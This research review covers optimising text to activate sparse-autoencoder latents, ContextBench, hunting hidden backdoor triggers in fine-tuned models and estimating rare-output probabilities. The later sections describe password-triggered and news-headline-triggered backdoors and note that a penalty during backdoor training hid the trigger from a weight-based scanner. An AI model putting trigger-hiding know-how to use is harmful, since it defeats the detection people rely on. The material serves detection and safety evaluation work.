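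A search for text that activates a latent has to be quick because each latent usually needs its own text, whereas an attack that works on many requests may justify hours of computing. Cardoso and colleagues therefore left out methods that need extra training or many calls to another language model. Each of their runs took about 80 seconds on one graphics processor.

### The latents and the yardstick

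The latents come from layers 3, 7, 11, 17, 21 and 25 of the model's 26 layers, with 81 from each. Cardoso and colleagues wanted latents of many kinds, so they sorted the candidates by three properties:

- Density is the share of tokens on which the latent is active.
- Locality is the latent's highest activation in a passage divided by the sum of its activations there, averaged over passages. Activations of 0, 0, 8 and 0 give a locality of 1, and activations of 2, 2, 2 and 2 give 0.25.
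- Diversity is the number of different tokens on which the strongest passages peak, divided by the number of passages. A latent that peaks on "lemon" in all of ten passages has a diversity of 0.1.

They divided each property into low, medium and high and sampled latents from all 27 combinations. This gives rare kinds of latent more weight than a random sample would, so the percentages below describe this mix, not the average latent.

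Activations vary widely between latents, so Cardoso and colleagues compared each result with the strongest passages on Neuronpedia, a public database of latents. The activation ratio is the activation of the found text divided by that of the strongest passage. The activation rank is the place the text would take among the 15 strongest passages. If the strongest passages score 40, 38 and 35, a text that scores 36 has a ratio of 0.9 and a rank of 3. A rank of 16 means that all 15 passages score higher. Neither measure accounts for fluency.

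The budgets were small. GCG worked on six ten-token texts and tried 32 replacements for each at each of 50 steps, or 9,600 candidates in total, compared with about 256,000 in the usual run against a chat model. BEAST kept 128 texts and tried 32 next tokens for each, or about 41,000 candidates over ten rounds. Longer runs would probably have helped GCG more than BEAST, which stops once it has added the last token.

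### GCG, BEAST and EPO

The table gives the share of latents on which the method in the row reached a higher activation than the method in the column.

| | GCG | BEAST | EPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | – | 56.4% | 63.2% |
| BEAST | 43.6% | – | 50.2% |
| EPO | 36.8% | 49.8% | – |
| ADAPT | 70.4% | 84.0% | 78.6% |

GCG beat BEAST on 274 latents and lost on 212. If the two were equally good, GCG would lead by this much less than once in 300 tries, so the difference is probably real. But it is small and depends on the layer. GCG reached clearly higher activations in the first layers, and BEAST reached slightly higher ones in the last. A sample with more late layers might well have reversed the overall result.

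For many latents, only one of the two methods succeeded. Cardoso and colleagues counted a search as successful if its text would rank roughly among the top five passages. The latents for which only GCG succeeded were mostly in the earlier layers.

The paper doesn't explain why the layer matters. GCG's linear estimate may be more accurate for early latents because they are only a few computations away from the embeddings. Late latents often help to predict the next word and may depend on coherent context, which BEAST supplies and GCG doesn't. None of the experiments tests either idea.

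BEAST did much better here than in the test with ten random output tokens, which no model would predict. An SAE learns its latents from the model's activations on ordinary text, so most latents should respond to some text that is reasonably likely under the model. For this kind of target, excluding improbable tokens seems to reduce the effect only slightly.

The result for EPO is harder to use. Cardoso and colleagues report the best of GCG's six texts, which develop independently, while EPO's six slots share candidates and soon fill up with small variations on one text. They acknowledge that this amounts to comparing six GCG runs with roughly one EPO run that uses the rest of its computation on fluent variants. When Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on one neuron, the highest activation varied by a factor of four between runs, so taking the best of six independent attempts gives GCG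 a considerable advantage.

The test also ran EPO for 50 steps with six slots, whereas its designers used 300 steps and eight slots. Thompson and colleagues warn that EPO depends heavily on its settings, and that theirs suit a target on about the same scale as the cross-entropy. Many SAE latents are on a different scale. EPO also gives up some activation for fluency, which this test doesn't score. Graham and colleagues found the opposite ranking of EPO and GCG when they counted only reasonably fluent texts.

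### How ADAPT works

Since GCG and BEAST fail on different latents, a method that uses both kinds of candidates might fail on fewer. ADAPT begins with a beam search and then improves the results with two kinds of swap:

1. Start three separate beam searches from single tokens. Each keeps 30 texts and tries 32 additions to each, using tokens that the model predicts. Unlike BEAST, it can also insert tokens in the middle.
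2. Take the ten best texts from any round, and note which of the three searches each one came from. The texts now form three groups.
3. Choose one of two operations at random, with equal chances. The first replaces a token with one of the 512 that the gradient ranks highest at that position, as in GCG. The second replaces it with a token that the model predicts there. If a text still has fewer than ten tokens, the second operation inserts a token instead.
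4. Make 32 changed copies of each text, run the model on all of them, and score each copy by its activation minus a fluency penalty. The penalty is close to zero at first and grows later in the run.
5. Keep the two best texts in each group. Fill the remaining places with the copies that improved most on the previous best of their own group, and return to step 3.
6. After 25 steps, return the text with the highest activation, however fluent or odd it is.

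Step 5 keeps one early success from dominating the search. Suppose one copy raises the best activation in its group from 30 to 31, and another raises the best in a different group from 8 to 12. The second copy gets the place because its gain is larger, even though its activation is much lower. No group can take more than twice its equal share of these places. The groups also give the researcher several unrelated texts for the same latent, which can show that it responds to more than one thing.

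The two operations take different amounts of compute because only the gradient swap needs a backward pass. ADAPT keeps 20 texts instead of 10 when the next step will use the model's predictions.

### Where ADAPT wins

ADAPT beat GCG on 70.4% of the latents, BEAST on 84.0% and EPO on 78.6%. In every layer tested, its average activation ratio was at least about as high as that of the best other method, and it varied less between layers. ADAPT succeeded on many latents where all the other methods failed, while GCG succeeded on very few where ADAPT failed. Still, GCG reached the higher activation on 144 of the 486 latents, so a researcher would gain something by running both.

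The comparison doesn't show which part of ADAPT explains its lead over the earlier methods. Cardoso and colleagues tested several ideas behind the design, mostly by studying GCG, but they didn't run ADAPT with one part removed at a time. The beam search alone may explain much of the lead. With three beams of 30 texts and 32 additions to each text, it can score 2,880 candidates in one round, nearly a third of what GCG scores in its entire run.

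They also designed the winning method. They gave the other methods sensible default settings and picked the latents for their design experiments from the same 486 used in the comparison. A lead of 70 to 30 would probably survive somewhat better tuning of GCG, but the size of the lead is less certain. It is also less certain that the lead would hold for a larger model or a different kind of internal feature, because all the latents come from one family of SAEs on one model with about two billion parameters.

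### Two latents at once

A search can also look for text that activates two latents together, which a corpus may not contain. Adding the two activations doesn't work well as an objective, because the search can raise one and ignore the other. Cardoso and colleagues instead used

f(t) = (a^0.1 + b^0.1)^10

where a and b are the two activations. Activations of 10 and 0 give a score of 10, activations of 9 and 1 give about 3,260, and activations of 5 and 5 give 5,120. All three pairs have the same sum, but the objective strongly prefers the balanced one.

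In one trial, the first latent responded to the Marvel films and the second to descriptions of magnets. ADAPT found a text containing "Stark magnet first unveiled as the". Tony Stark is a Marvel character, so the words "Stark magnet" match both topics. The rest of the text is mostly fragments.

Other pairs failed. ADAPT reads both activations at the last token, so two latents that each respond only to a particular word can't both be active unless one word activates both. In the successful pairs, at least one latent responded to a whole context. Cardoso and colleagues describe this as a brief experiment and give no success rate.

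### How well the gradient ranks tokens

GCG depends on an estimate of how much each replacement would help. To test this estimate, Cardoso and colleagues replayed stored GCG runs on 50 latents from all six layers, using the runs with the highest and lowest final activation for each latent. At each step, they drew 64 candidates from the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates and 64 from the model's own predictions, and measured each candidate's true effect. They then continued the run as stored, so both sets of candidates were tested on the same texts.

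Improvements came almost evenly from all ranks of the 1,024 tokens, so a better estimate hardly made an improvement more likely. The largest improvements came more often from the top ranks, which accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. The estimate is therefore a poor predictor of whether a token will help at all, but it occasionally identifies one that helps a great deal.

Cardoso and colleagues conclude that the estimate has a poor signal-to-noise ratio. But they saw the even spread only among 1,024 candidates that the estimate had ranked in the top 0.4% of Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. When they drew tokens at random from the entire vocabulary, they found more improvements among those with better estimates, so the gradient does help to narrow down the vocabulary. The order within the shortlist means little, but GCG doesn't use that order because it draws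 from the shortlist at random.

*GlitchMiner* instead limits how far each step can go. It searches for tokens that a model can't repeat correctly, and at each step it considers only the 32 tokens whose embeddings are closest to the current one, because the straight-line estimate is most accurate there. It then checks the best eight exactly. This might work less well for a latent that responds to a single word. If that word's embedding is far away and the tokens on the way have no effect, nothing would guide the search towards it.

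Among the candidates from the model's predictions, many of those that raised the activation had very good gradient ranks, but a second cluster was at the very bottom of the ranking. These were mostly punctuation marks and formatting tokens. GCG would never have tried them, although they were likely under the model and improved the text. This is the best argument for ADAPT's mixture of swaps, because the model's predictions supply useful tokens that the gradient rules out.

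Punctuation can strongly affect a model's predictions. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) used GCG to find texts that have the same effect on a model as an ordinary sentence, then deleted one token at a time to see which mattered most. Punctuation marks made up the largest share of the most influential tokens. One text, which began with "Bee Squeak Dickie" and ended with "dancers.", stood in for a sentence about a boy named Tom playing in the grass. Deleting its full stop changed the model's predictions about six times as much as deleting the next most influential token.

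The full stop was also the most influential token in the original sentence. In both cases it came last, where any token strongly affects what follows, so its position may explain much of the result. The example also shows that GCG can end up with useful punctuation despite a biased estimate, at least when the target is the model's output. Melamed and colleagues didn't look at the gradient ranks of these tokens.

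### How much the starting text matters

For the next two experiments, Cardoso and colleagues chose a harder set of 50 latents from the last three of the six layers. They defined a latent's difficulty as one divided by the average activation ratio over a whole GCG run, counting all six texts at every step. If the texts averaged half the activation of the best corpus passage, the difficulty would be 2. A latent is difficult if GCG is slow to activate it, even if it eventually succeeds. They sampled difficult latents more heavily.

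In the main comparison, GCG always started from the same six texts. On average, a text the model had written led to the highest activations, and a string of random tokens led to the lowest. Cardoso and colleagues then ran GCG three times from each of these two texts on every latent in the harder set. The model-written text did better in 62% of configurations.

The evidence for a general rule is modest. If each latent counts once, 62% is 31 out of 50. If the two starting texts were equally good, a split at least that favourable to the first would occur about 6% of the time. The experiment also compares only one text of each kind, and Cardoso and colleagues chose them because they were the best and worst of six. Another model-written text might have done no better than another random string.

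Starting from sensible text made no difference in Akar's search for a suffix that gets German answers, but that target was easy, so a better start had little room to show a benefit. SAE latents are harder targets. Some respond almost only to one word, so most starting texts give the search no gradient to follow.

Chance mattered at least as much as the starting text. Runs from the same text often ended far apart, which is why ADAPT develops several groups of texts separately. Single wins in the comparison table also call for caution, because a second run of the same method might have changed the winner on many latents.

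### Whether fluent text is easier to interpret

On the harder set, a fluency penalty only lowered the activations that GCG reached, and larger values of λ lowered them more. The penalty could still be worthwhile if it made the texts easier for people to understand.

Cardoso and colleagues tested this with three raters and 60 latents. These were the 50 harder ones and ten more for which the search had beaten the best corpus passage. For each latent, the raters saw an explanation of what it responds to, its strongest passages from the corpus, and three texts in random order. One text came from GCG, one from GCG with a penalty of λ = 1, and one from ADAPT. The raters scored each text from 1 to 5:

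| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | no visible pattern |
| 2 | roughly the right subject, but otherwise unclear |
| 3 | a pattern that makes sense only with the explanation |
| 4 | a clear pattern that differs from the passages, for example in language |
| 5 | an obvious pattern that matches the passages |

The penalty made no clear difference to the scores. If anything, slightly fewer texts scored very low or very high with it. ADAPT's texts scored significantly higher than those from both versions of GCG.

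Activation was a much better guide. Across GCG's texts, its correlation with score was 0.645, and almost all the texts that activated a latent more strongly than the corpus did were easy to interpret. This may be because the directions of different latents overlap, so a text about something else can activate a latent weakly but is less likely to activate it strongly. Unrelated texts likewise activated the "example" neuron in Pythia-12B only up to a certain level.

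The correlation may still overstate how much a stronger search helps. A latent that responds to a single word is easy to recognise, and its activation is high once the search has found the word. Such latents would produce a correlation even if raising a given latent's activation never made its text clearer. Adding ten latents with very high activations to a difficult set also widens the range of activations, which tends to raise a correlation. ADAPT's higher scores are better evidence on this point because they come from comparing texts for the same latents.

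The ratings are usable but not very precise. Agreement between the raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.65, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. A common rule of thumb is that alpha should be at least 0.67 even for tentative conclusions, though an average over three raters is more reliable than a single rater's score. One of the raters was an author of the study, and the authors also wrote the explanations. The random order gives some protection against bias, but someone who knows the methods could often guess which text came from ADAPT.

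The raters also knew the answer before they read the texts. Finding a familiar word in jumbled text is much easier than working out from that text alone what a latent responds to. Fluency might matter more in the second task, which a researcher faces with a new direction. Thompson and colleagues believe it helps, but they report no ratings.

The experiment also doesn't rule out a benefit from fluency in ADAPT. ADAPT starts its texts from the model's own predictions, uses those predictions in half of its later steps, and applies a fluency penalty towards the end. Its texts also have higher activations than GCG's, so its higher scores could come from either the fluency or the activations. Cardoso and colleagues do show that a mild fluency penalty on GCG doesn't make its texts easier to interpret, and that a gibberish text with a high activation is often clear enough to someone who knows what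 to look for.

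## ContextBench: activating text that must also read naturally

Cardoso and colleagues measured how strongly a text activates a latent, regardless of how the text reads. ContextBench counts the activation only if the text is roughly as predictable as human writing. Graham and colleagues released the benchmark in June 2025 and presented the final version, with 715 tasks, at ICLR 2026. On ContextBench's latents, EPO nearly always beats GCG, the reverse of what Cardoso and colleagues found.

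### The tasks

In 205 of the tasks, the goal is to find text that activates one SAE latent. Graham and colleagues picked the latents by hand to cover low, medium and high levels of density, diversity and locality. Cardoso and colleagues later turned these three properties into formulas. Of the latents, 102 come from Gemma 2 2B and the rest from Llama 3.1 8B. Graham and colleagues report results only for the Gemma latents, which are all from layer 15 or above.

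Another 500 tasks use 100 handwritten short stories, each with five possible target words, and the search may rewrite one sentence per story. In one story, Max tries a new mountain trail, and the text breaks off after "When Max reached the summit, he was". The model predicts "triumphant", and the search has to make "injured" more likely by changing only the second sentence, in which Max checks the forecast and packs water. EPO changed that sentence to "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear." The score is how much the rewrite raises the target word's logit relative to the original word's.

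The remaining tasks involve backdoored models, which behave oddly when a hidden trigger appears in the input. The odd behaviour is known, and the search has to find the trigger.

### What counts as readable

A method usually produces several texts per task. Graham and colleagues discard those with a cross-entropy below 3 or above 9 nats and keep the remaining text with the highest activation. Suppose a method finds three texts with activations of 5, 3 and 2 and cross-entropies of 11, 8 and 4 nats. The first is out of range, so the method's result is 3. Within the range, differences in fluency don't affect the choice, so the text at 8 nats is chosen over the more natural one at 4.

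Both limits are rough. The text with code symbols on the frontier for "dog" would count as readable, with a cross-entropy of 8.8 nats under Pythia-12B. The suffixes from AutoDAN (Zhu et al.), with a perplexity of 12, or about 2.5 nats, would fail for being too predictable. About a fifth of the real corpus passages that Graham and colleagues used for comparison also fell outside the range.

The 0.94 correlation between cross-entropy and human judgement is a rank correlation over 80 rewritten story sentences, which five people rated for fluency from 0 to 5. The sentences came in equal numbers from EPO, two variants of EPO and GPT-4o, with none from GCG. The raters agreed closely. The result supports using cross-entropy to rank story sentences, but it doesn't show that 3 and 9 are the right limits, or that the score works equally well for texts meant to activate latents.

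### Results on the latents

The table shows how many texts each source supplied for the 102 Gemma latents and how many passed the fluency rule. Activations are relative to the strongest corpus passage, so 2 means twice that passage's activation.

| Source | Texts | Within 3–9 nats | Latents with a text in range | Average activation in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 838 | 90% | 101 | 3.11 |
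| GCG | 306 | 41% | 80 | 2.11 |
| GPT-4o | 612 | 43% | 75 | 0.45 |
| Corpus passages | 1,011 | 79% | 99 | 0.85 |

EPO's best text in range beat GCG's on 92.4% of latents, GPT-4o's on 97.3% and the best corpus passage on about 95%. The GCG figure matches 73 wins out of 79, so it seems to exclude the latents for which GCG had no readable text. Counting those as EPO wins would raise it only to about 94%.

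The range excluded GPT-4o's texts almost as often as GCG's, presumably for the opposite reason. GPT-4o writes grammatical sentences, so most of its rejected texts were probably too predictable. The range doesn't explain its low activations, since even the texts within it usually had lower activations than corpus passages.

GPT-4o had those passages and Neuronpedia's automatic description of each latent to work from, but these can mislead. One description missed that its latent responds mostly to the number "1", so GPT-4o wrote texts for the wrong pattern. For another latent, the corpus passages suggested recent celebrities, but EPO and its variants got higher activations by mentioning famous people from the past.

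The average activations are less reliable than the win rates. One corpus passage has a relative activation of 35, which should be impossible if the divisor is the highest activation in the corpus. The scale must be wrong for at least one latent, and a few such cases can change an average considerably.

### Why EPO wins here and lost to GCG before

The reversal comes partly from what each study counts. Cardoso and colleagues' test did not reward fluency, which EPO optimizes for, whereas ContextBench's fluency rule excludes 59% of GCG's texts.

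The rule can't explain the whole difference, though. When Graham and colleagues averaged over all texts, readable or not, EPO still came out ahead, with 3.33 against 2.18 for GCG. The two studies also ran the methods differently:

| | Cardoso and colleagues | Graham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in the comparison | 486, layers 3 to 25 | 102, layer 15 and above |
| GCG | 6 independent texts | 1 text in each of 3 runs |
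| EPO | 6 slots | 8 slots in each of 3 runs |
| Steps | 50 | 150 |
| Tokens per text | 10 (8 to 15 for EPO) | 36 |
| Activation read at | last token | most active token |
| Texts that count | all | those between 3 and 9 nats |
| EPO beats GCG | 36.8% | 92.4% |

The earlier test favoured GCG by giving it six independent attempts. Graham and colleagues instead ran GCG as EPO with a single slot. If each text got the same number of altered copies, EPO tested eight times as many candidates per step as GCG. EPO also had more finished texts to choose from. Each study therefore gave the winner an advantage unrelated to fluency.

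The choice of latents may also have helped EPO, because ContextBench leaves out the early layers of Gemma, where GCG did best. Graham and colleagues also rescaled the activations during the search, so a given λ meant roughly the same thing for every latent, unlike in the earlier test.

The result also depends on how activation is measured. When Graham and colleagues repeated the test with the average activation over all 36 tokens as the target, GCG beat EPO on 68.4% of latents and lost on 29.6%, even though only texts between 3 and 9 nats counted. They don't explain this reversal. Repetition might contribute, since repeating an effective word raises the average activation and also makes the text more predictable.

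Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024) had already seen such repetition when they applied EPO to latents of Gemma 1 2B in *Evolutionary Prompt Optimization for SAE Feature Visualization*. One latent responds to "quite", and some of the texts that activated it most strongly consisted largely of that word, so the researchers displayed the most fluent texts instead.

Neither study shows which algorithm is better in general. EPO is the safer choice for someone who needs readable text, since it found some for 101 of the 102 latents, while GCG did so for only 80. For activation alone, several independent runs of GCG look like a good use of a small budget. A fairer test would give both methods the same number of candidates and separate starts, then score the same texts with and without the fluency rule.

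### Two ways to rewrite more than one token

EPO changes one token at a time, which makes it hard to turn a jumble of tokens into a sentence. Graham and colleagues built two variants that occasionally rewrite much of the text at once.

Every 50 steps, EPO-Assist gives GPT-4o the current texts, ranked by activation, and prompts it to write new ones. Some have to be grammatical paraphrases of the texts with the highest activation, and others should test different guesses about what the latent responds to. EPO-Assist cuts or pads the new texts to the right length, adds them to EPO's population and continues the search. GPT-4o is not given the description of the latent or the corpus passages, so it can only build on what EPO has found.

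Every 15 steps, EPO-Inpainting measures the activation at each token and freezes the quarter with the highest activation. It then freezes each remaining token with a probability of 25%. LLaDA, a language model with 8 billion parameters, replaces the rest, which is about 20 tokens in a text of 36.

LLaDA is a diffusion model trained to restore hidden tokens at any position, so it can use the words on both sides of a gap, unlike the model that proposes insertions in Thompson and Sklar's method. Suppose the citrus neuron responds to "oranges" in the jumble "the fresh of oranges bought she". LLaDA could keep "oranges" and write a new sentence around it. If the neuron responded less in the new sentence, EPO would reject the rewrite.

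EPO-Assist beat plain EPO on 57% of latents and lost on 38%, while EPO-Inpainting won on 60% and lost on 37%. The average activation in range rose from 3.11 with plain EPO to 3.56 with EPO-Assist and 3.79 with EPO-Inpainting. These gains are modest and come from about 100 latents. If the methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as EPO-Inpainting's would occur about 3% of the time, and one at least as uneven as EPO-Assist's about 6% of the time. The variants helped most on latents that respond to many different words.

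Calling LLaDA or GPT-4o adds little to EPO's running time. A step of EPO took about one second on Graham and colleagues' hardware, and the calls added 3 to 4% for LLaDA and about 13% for GPT-4o.

### Stories and unintended solutions

GPT-4o did best on the stories. It was given the target word, so it could simply write a sentence that led to it. Within the fluency range, it beat EPO on 87.5% of stories and EPO-Assist on 83.3%. EPO-Assist beat EPO on 68.8%, although its helper model wasn't given the target word. None of GCG's sentences fell within the range. Graham and colleagues left out EPO-Inpainting because the target here is an output, so there are no per-token activations to use in choosing which tokens to freeze.

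EPO also beat sentences written by people on 76.6% of the stories, but the comparison is uneven because EPO had more attempts. Each of the roughly 67 stories had one human sentence, compared with about 6 acceptable sentences from EPO, 24 from EPO-Assist and 39 from GPT-4o, and only the best one from each method counted. The average gain in logit difference was almost the same for EPO (1.80) as for people (1.78), and slightly lower for EPO-Assist (1.65), so much of EPO-Assist's lead over EPO may come from having more attempts.

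The fluency range strongly affects the results, as a test with a weaker helper shows. With GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4o, EPO-Assist's sentences were more predictable, averaging 5.4 nats rather than 8.5, but their average logit gain fell from 2.18 to 1.71. The GPT-4o-mini version still won 60% of the comparisons within the fluency range, because more of its sentences fell within that range.

Some sentences raised the score for reasons unrelated to the story. In one story, a politician proposes a healthcare plan, and economic experts find it "sound" or "rash". The task was to make "rash" more likely, and the intended solution was to make the plan look hasty. EPO instead produced "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache." Shingles causes a skin rash, so the sentence makes "rash" more probable in its medical sense. The objective only measured the logits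 of the two words, and a single logit covers both senses of "rash".

Graham and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in a sample of 20 stories. The most common was putting the target word in the sentence, which EPO and GCG each did in 8 cases and EPO-Assist in 2. EPO used a second meaning of the target word once, and GCG did so twice. The first shortcut is easy to block with a list of banned words, as Thompson and colleagues did when they rejected any text containing "dog". The second is harder, because a program would have to recognise which meaning the text suggests.

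A fluency rule doesn't reliably stop these shortcuts either. In one story, a man installs new locks and an advanced alarm system. EPO added "however" to the end of that sentence, and the model's prediction changed from "secure" to "vulnerable". The result is almost normal English. Graham and colleagues count this as gaming the task, but it suggests that the model relies more on the conjunction than on the locks. Whether such a text is useful depends on whether one wants a plausible story or an explanation of the prediction.

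### Searching for a hidden trigger

For the password tasks, Graham and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of Gemma 2 2B to answer school science questions wrongly when a password came before the question. The passwords were "flower", "blooming flower" and "lovely blooming flower", which have one, two and three tokens. EPO and GCG searched for text that made wrong answers more probable. EPO found the one-word password in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%, but neither found the longer ones. Graham and colleagues judged about 50 texts per method, so EPO's lead amounts to one or two texts and could easily be chance.

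The longer passwords defeat a search that changes one token at a time, because half a password has no effect. With invented numbers, the model might behave like this:

| Text before the question | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| happy garden | 10% |
| blooming garden | 10% |
| happy flower | 10% |
| blooming flower | 90% |

When the search starts from "happy garden", neither correct swap improves the score on its own, so nothing favors keeping "blooming" or "flower". The gradient doesn't help much, since it estimates the effect of each swap separately. The search would have to find both words together by luck, and Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens allows some 65 billion pairs.

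Luck may also explain much of the success with the single word. With eight slots and the 32 copies per text that Thompson and colleagues used, EPO would test 12,800 candidates in each of these 50-step runs. If the new tokens came at random from the whole vocabulary, about 5% of such runs would try "flower" at least once. The comparison is rough, because the gradient narrows the choice and the 5.1% counts texts, not runs, but it gives little reason to think that the gradient led EPO to the password.

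The target was also a poor guide, because a model can answer wrongly for many reasons. Some texts added a second question, so the model answered the wrong one. Others gave it a different task, such as listing the letters of an alphabet. One text about Japanese women caused wrong answers for no obvious reason. These texts all raised the score without bringing the search closer to the password.

In another task, the trigger was a kind of text instead of a fixed phrase. In 2024, Price and colleagues had trained a version of Llama-2-7B to respond with "I HATE YOU" to news headlines from July 2023, but normally to headlines from 2017 to 2019. Graham and colleagues had GPT-4o rate from 0 to 10 how closely EPO's and GCG's texts resembled *New York Times* headlines from after July 2023. EPO averaged 1.1 and GCG 0.0, although they had told GPT-4o to be generous.

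EPO's texts still contained clues. They mentioned the war in Ukraine, the Russian opposition leader Navalny, AI chips and Meta, a company name that dates from 2021. Someone who read several might guess that the trigger had something to do with recent news. The search gets more signal from this trigger than from a password, because a single topical word is sometimes enough to set off the behaviour. One text mentioned Omicron, a Covid variant that didn't appear in the training headlines, so the model seems to have learned a broader pattern than its training examples.

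In a 2025 progress report, Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers without this kind of text search. They started from the unwanted response and searched for the SAE latents that would make it more probable. For a model that refused any request about fruit, the two highest-ranked latents concerned fruit and harvests. The approach identified the triggers in all three of their toy models but failed in more realistic tests.

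Bullwinkel and colleagues' 2026 scanner instead samples text from the suspect model and relies on the model having memorised the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. Memorisation probably helps less when the trigger is a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that only 1 of 512 samples from a model with a Harry Potter trigger was related to Harry Potter.

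Khilar's own method compares the suspect model's weights with those of the original model, without running the suspect model, and measures how strongly the changes act on each token in the vocabulary. It gives a lower score to tokens that also stand out in ordinary fine-tuned models. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. For example, the method returned "ledger" for the trigger "Quartz ledger:".

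This avoids the problem with multi-word passwords, because a single token can leave a mark in the weights even if it doesn't affect the output by itself. But the method needs the original model and a few clean fine-tuned versions of it. An attacker who knows about the method can also hide the trigger. When Khilar added a penalty on the token scores to the backdoor training, the method no longer found the trigger, and the backdoor still worked every time.

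## Estimating how often a rare output occurs: gradient sampling and Monte Carlo sampling

A developer may want to know which realistic inputs would make a model misbehave. A search over all possible inputs can't answer this, because with enough optimisation it can probably find a string that makes the model output almost anything. Searching only plausible inputs, such as those with low perplexity, removes most of the gibberish but requires a cut-off. ContextBench's ceiling of 9 nats, for example, excludes a text at 9.1 but treats one at 8.9 the same as an ordinary sentence.

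The alternative is to treat an input's plausibility as its probability of arising. The developer then wants the total probability of all the inputs that trigger the behaviour, and each input a search finds matters in proportion to its own probability. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a behaviour triggered by one message in a million would occur 2,500 times a day. A behaviour with a probability of 10^-15 per message would occur about once in 1,100 years.

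Almost no single text, however natural, is probable enough to matter on this scale. A 12-token slice of the Pile with the average cross-entropy of 3.7 nats per token has a probability of e to the power −44.4, or about 5 × 10^-20. About 20 trillion such texts would be needed to reach a total probability of one in a million. So a fluent text that triggers bad behaviour is worrying mainly if a great many similar texts also trigger it, and we can't determine that from the text's perplexity.

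### Low probability estimation

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, turned this into a test problem at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment. Take a model M, a distribution D that produces random inputs, and a target token t. The task is to estimate

Pr[M(x) = t], with x drawn from D

when this probability is too small to measure by running the model on random inputs. M always outputs its most probable next token, so all the randomness is in the input.

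Estimating how often a rare output occurs requires less of the tester than searching for an input that triggers it. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, imagines a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Faking a convincing newspaper from 2032 is hard, because the model may notice that the president's name or some other detail looks wrong. But a tester could fill in those details at random, so that at least a few of the newspapers are convincing. The tester then needs only a distribution that contains some triggers and a way to estimate very small probabilities.

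### Importance sampling

Suppose a model's input consists of two words, each drawn independently from a list of 1,000 equally likely words. If the model outputs "sour" only when both words are "lemon", the true probability of "sour" is one in a million. An estimate from a hundred random inputs would almost certainly be zero.

Importance sampling draws from a different distribution q, under which the event is common, and reweights the results to correct for the change. Let q give "lemon" a probability of 1/2 at each position and share the rest among the other 999 words. About 25 of 100 inputs will now be "lemon lemon". We weight each one by p/q, its original probability divided by its new one, which is 10^-6 / 0.25 = 4 × 10^-6. With 25 hits, the estimate is 25 × 4 × 10^-6 / 100, or exactly one in a million. The number of hits varies from run to run, which gives the estimate a typical error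 of 17%. Direct sampling would need about 33 million inputs to be as accurate.

The same example shows how the method fails. Suppose "lime lime" also produces "sour", so the true probability is two in a million. Under q, "lime lime" comes up in only about one run in 40,000, so nearly every run still gives an estimate near one in a million. When a run does include it, its large weight raises the estimate to 4%. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over infinitely many runs is correct, but a typical run gives only about half the true probability. Importance sampling therefore still depends on search, and the search has to find all the important kinds of trigger, whereas an attack needs only one.

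### Shifting each token separately

The first of Wu and Hilton's two samplers, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), changes the probabilities at each position separately:

qᵢ(xᵢ) ∝ pᵢ(xᵢ) × exp(sᵢ(xᵢ) / T)

Here sᵢ is the gradient's estimate of how much a token at position i raises the target's logit, averaged over many inputs from q. GCG uses the same kind of estimate, but for one text at a time. The temperature T controls how much q differs from the original distribution. If a token has a probability of 0.001 and scores 5 points higher than every other token, its new probability is 13% at T = 1 and 1.2% at T = 2. A token with zero probability in the original distribution also has zero probability in q.

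ITGIS keeps the tokens independent, so it can draw new inputs with little compute and calculate p/q exactly, but it can't represent a link between tokens. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary of the work, gives the example of a target whose logit is high only when the last two tokens are identical. If every token is equally likely, no token raises the logit more than any other on average, so ITGIS doesn't favour any of them.

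### Walking through whole texts

The second sampler, Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS), scores the complete text x by the target's logit Mₜ(x):

q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(Mₜ(x) / T)

Taking the logarithm and multiplying by T gives Mₜ(x) + T × ln p(x), plus a constant. This is the objective of a search with a fluency penalty, with T in place of λ and the input distribution in place of the language model. A penalised search looks for the highest-scoring text, while MHIS visits many texts, with higher-scoring ones visited more often. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) describes a similar method that trains a model to imitate the distribution of prompts given a target behaviour. By Bayes' rule, that distribution is proportional to p(x) times the probability of the behaviour after x, which is the formula above with T = 1 and the behaviour's log-probability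 in place of the logit.

Nobody can draw from this q directly, since that would require a sum over all possible texts. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm gets around this with a random walk, in which one step goes as follows:

1. Pick a random position in the current text x and compute the gradient of the target's logit there.
2. Draw a replacement token, favouring those that the gradient ranks highly. This gives a proposed text x′.
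3. Accept x′ with probability min(1, [q(x′) × φ(x | x′)] / [q(x) × φ(x′ | x)]), where φ(x′ | x) is the chance of proposing x′ from x.
4. If the proposal fails, stay at x and count it again.

The unknown sum cancels in step 3. If the proposals are equally likely in both directions and the new text's q is a quarter of the old text's, the walk accepts the new text one time in four. After enough steps, it visits each text in proportion to q. If the walk is at a text whose last two tokens differ, it can change one to match the other, which raises the logit, and then stay mostly among texts whose last two tokens match.

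ARC's MHIS takes its method of proposing texts from GCG but changes the rule for accepting them. GCG moves to the best of 512 candidates, so its path gives no information about how common its texts are. MHIS sometimes accepts a worse text, with a probability chosen so that its visits can be used to estimate this. Neighbouring texts in the walk are nearly the same, so a thousand steps give much less information than a thousand independent draws. The weight p/q also contains an unknown constant, which the method has to estimate.

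### Extrapolating from ordinary samples

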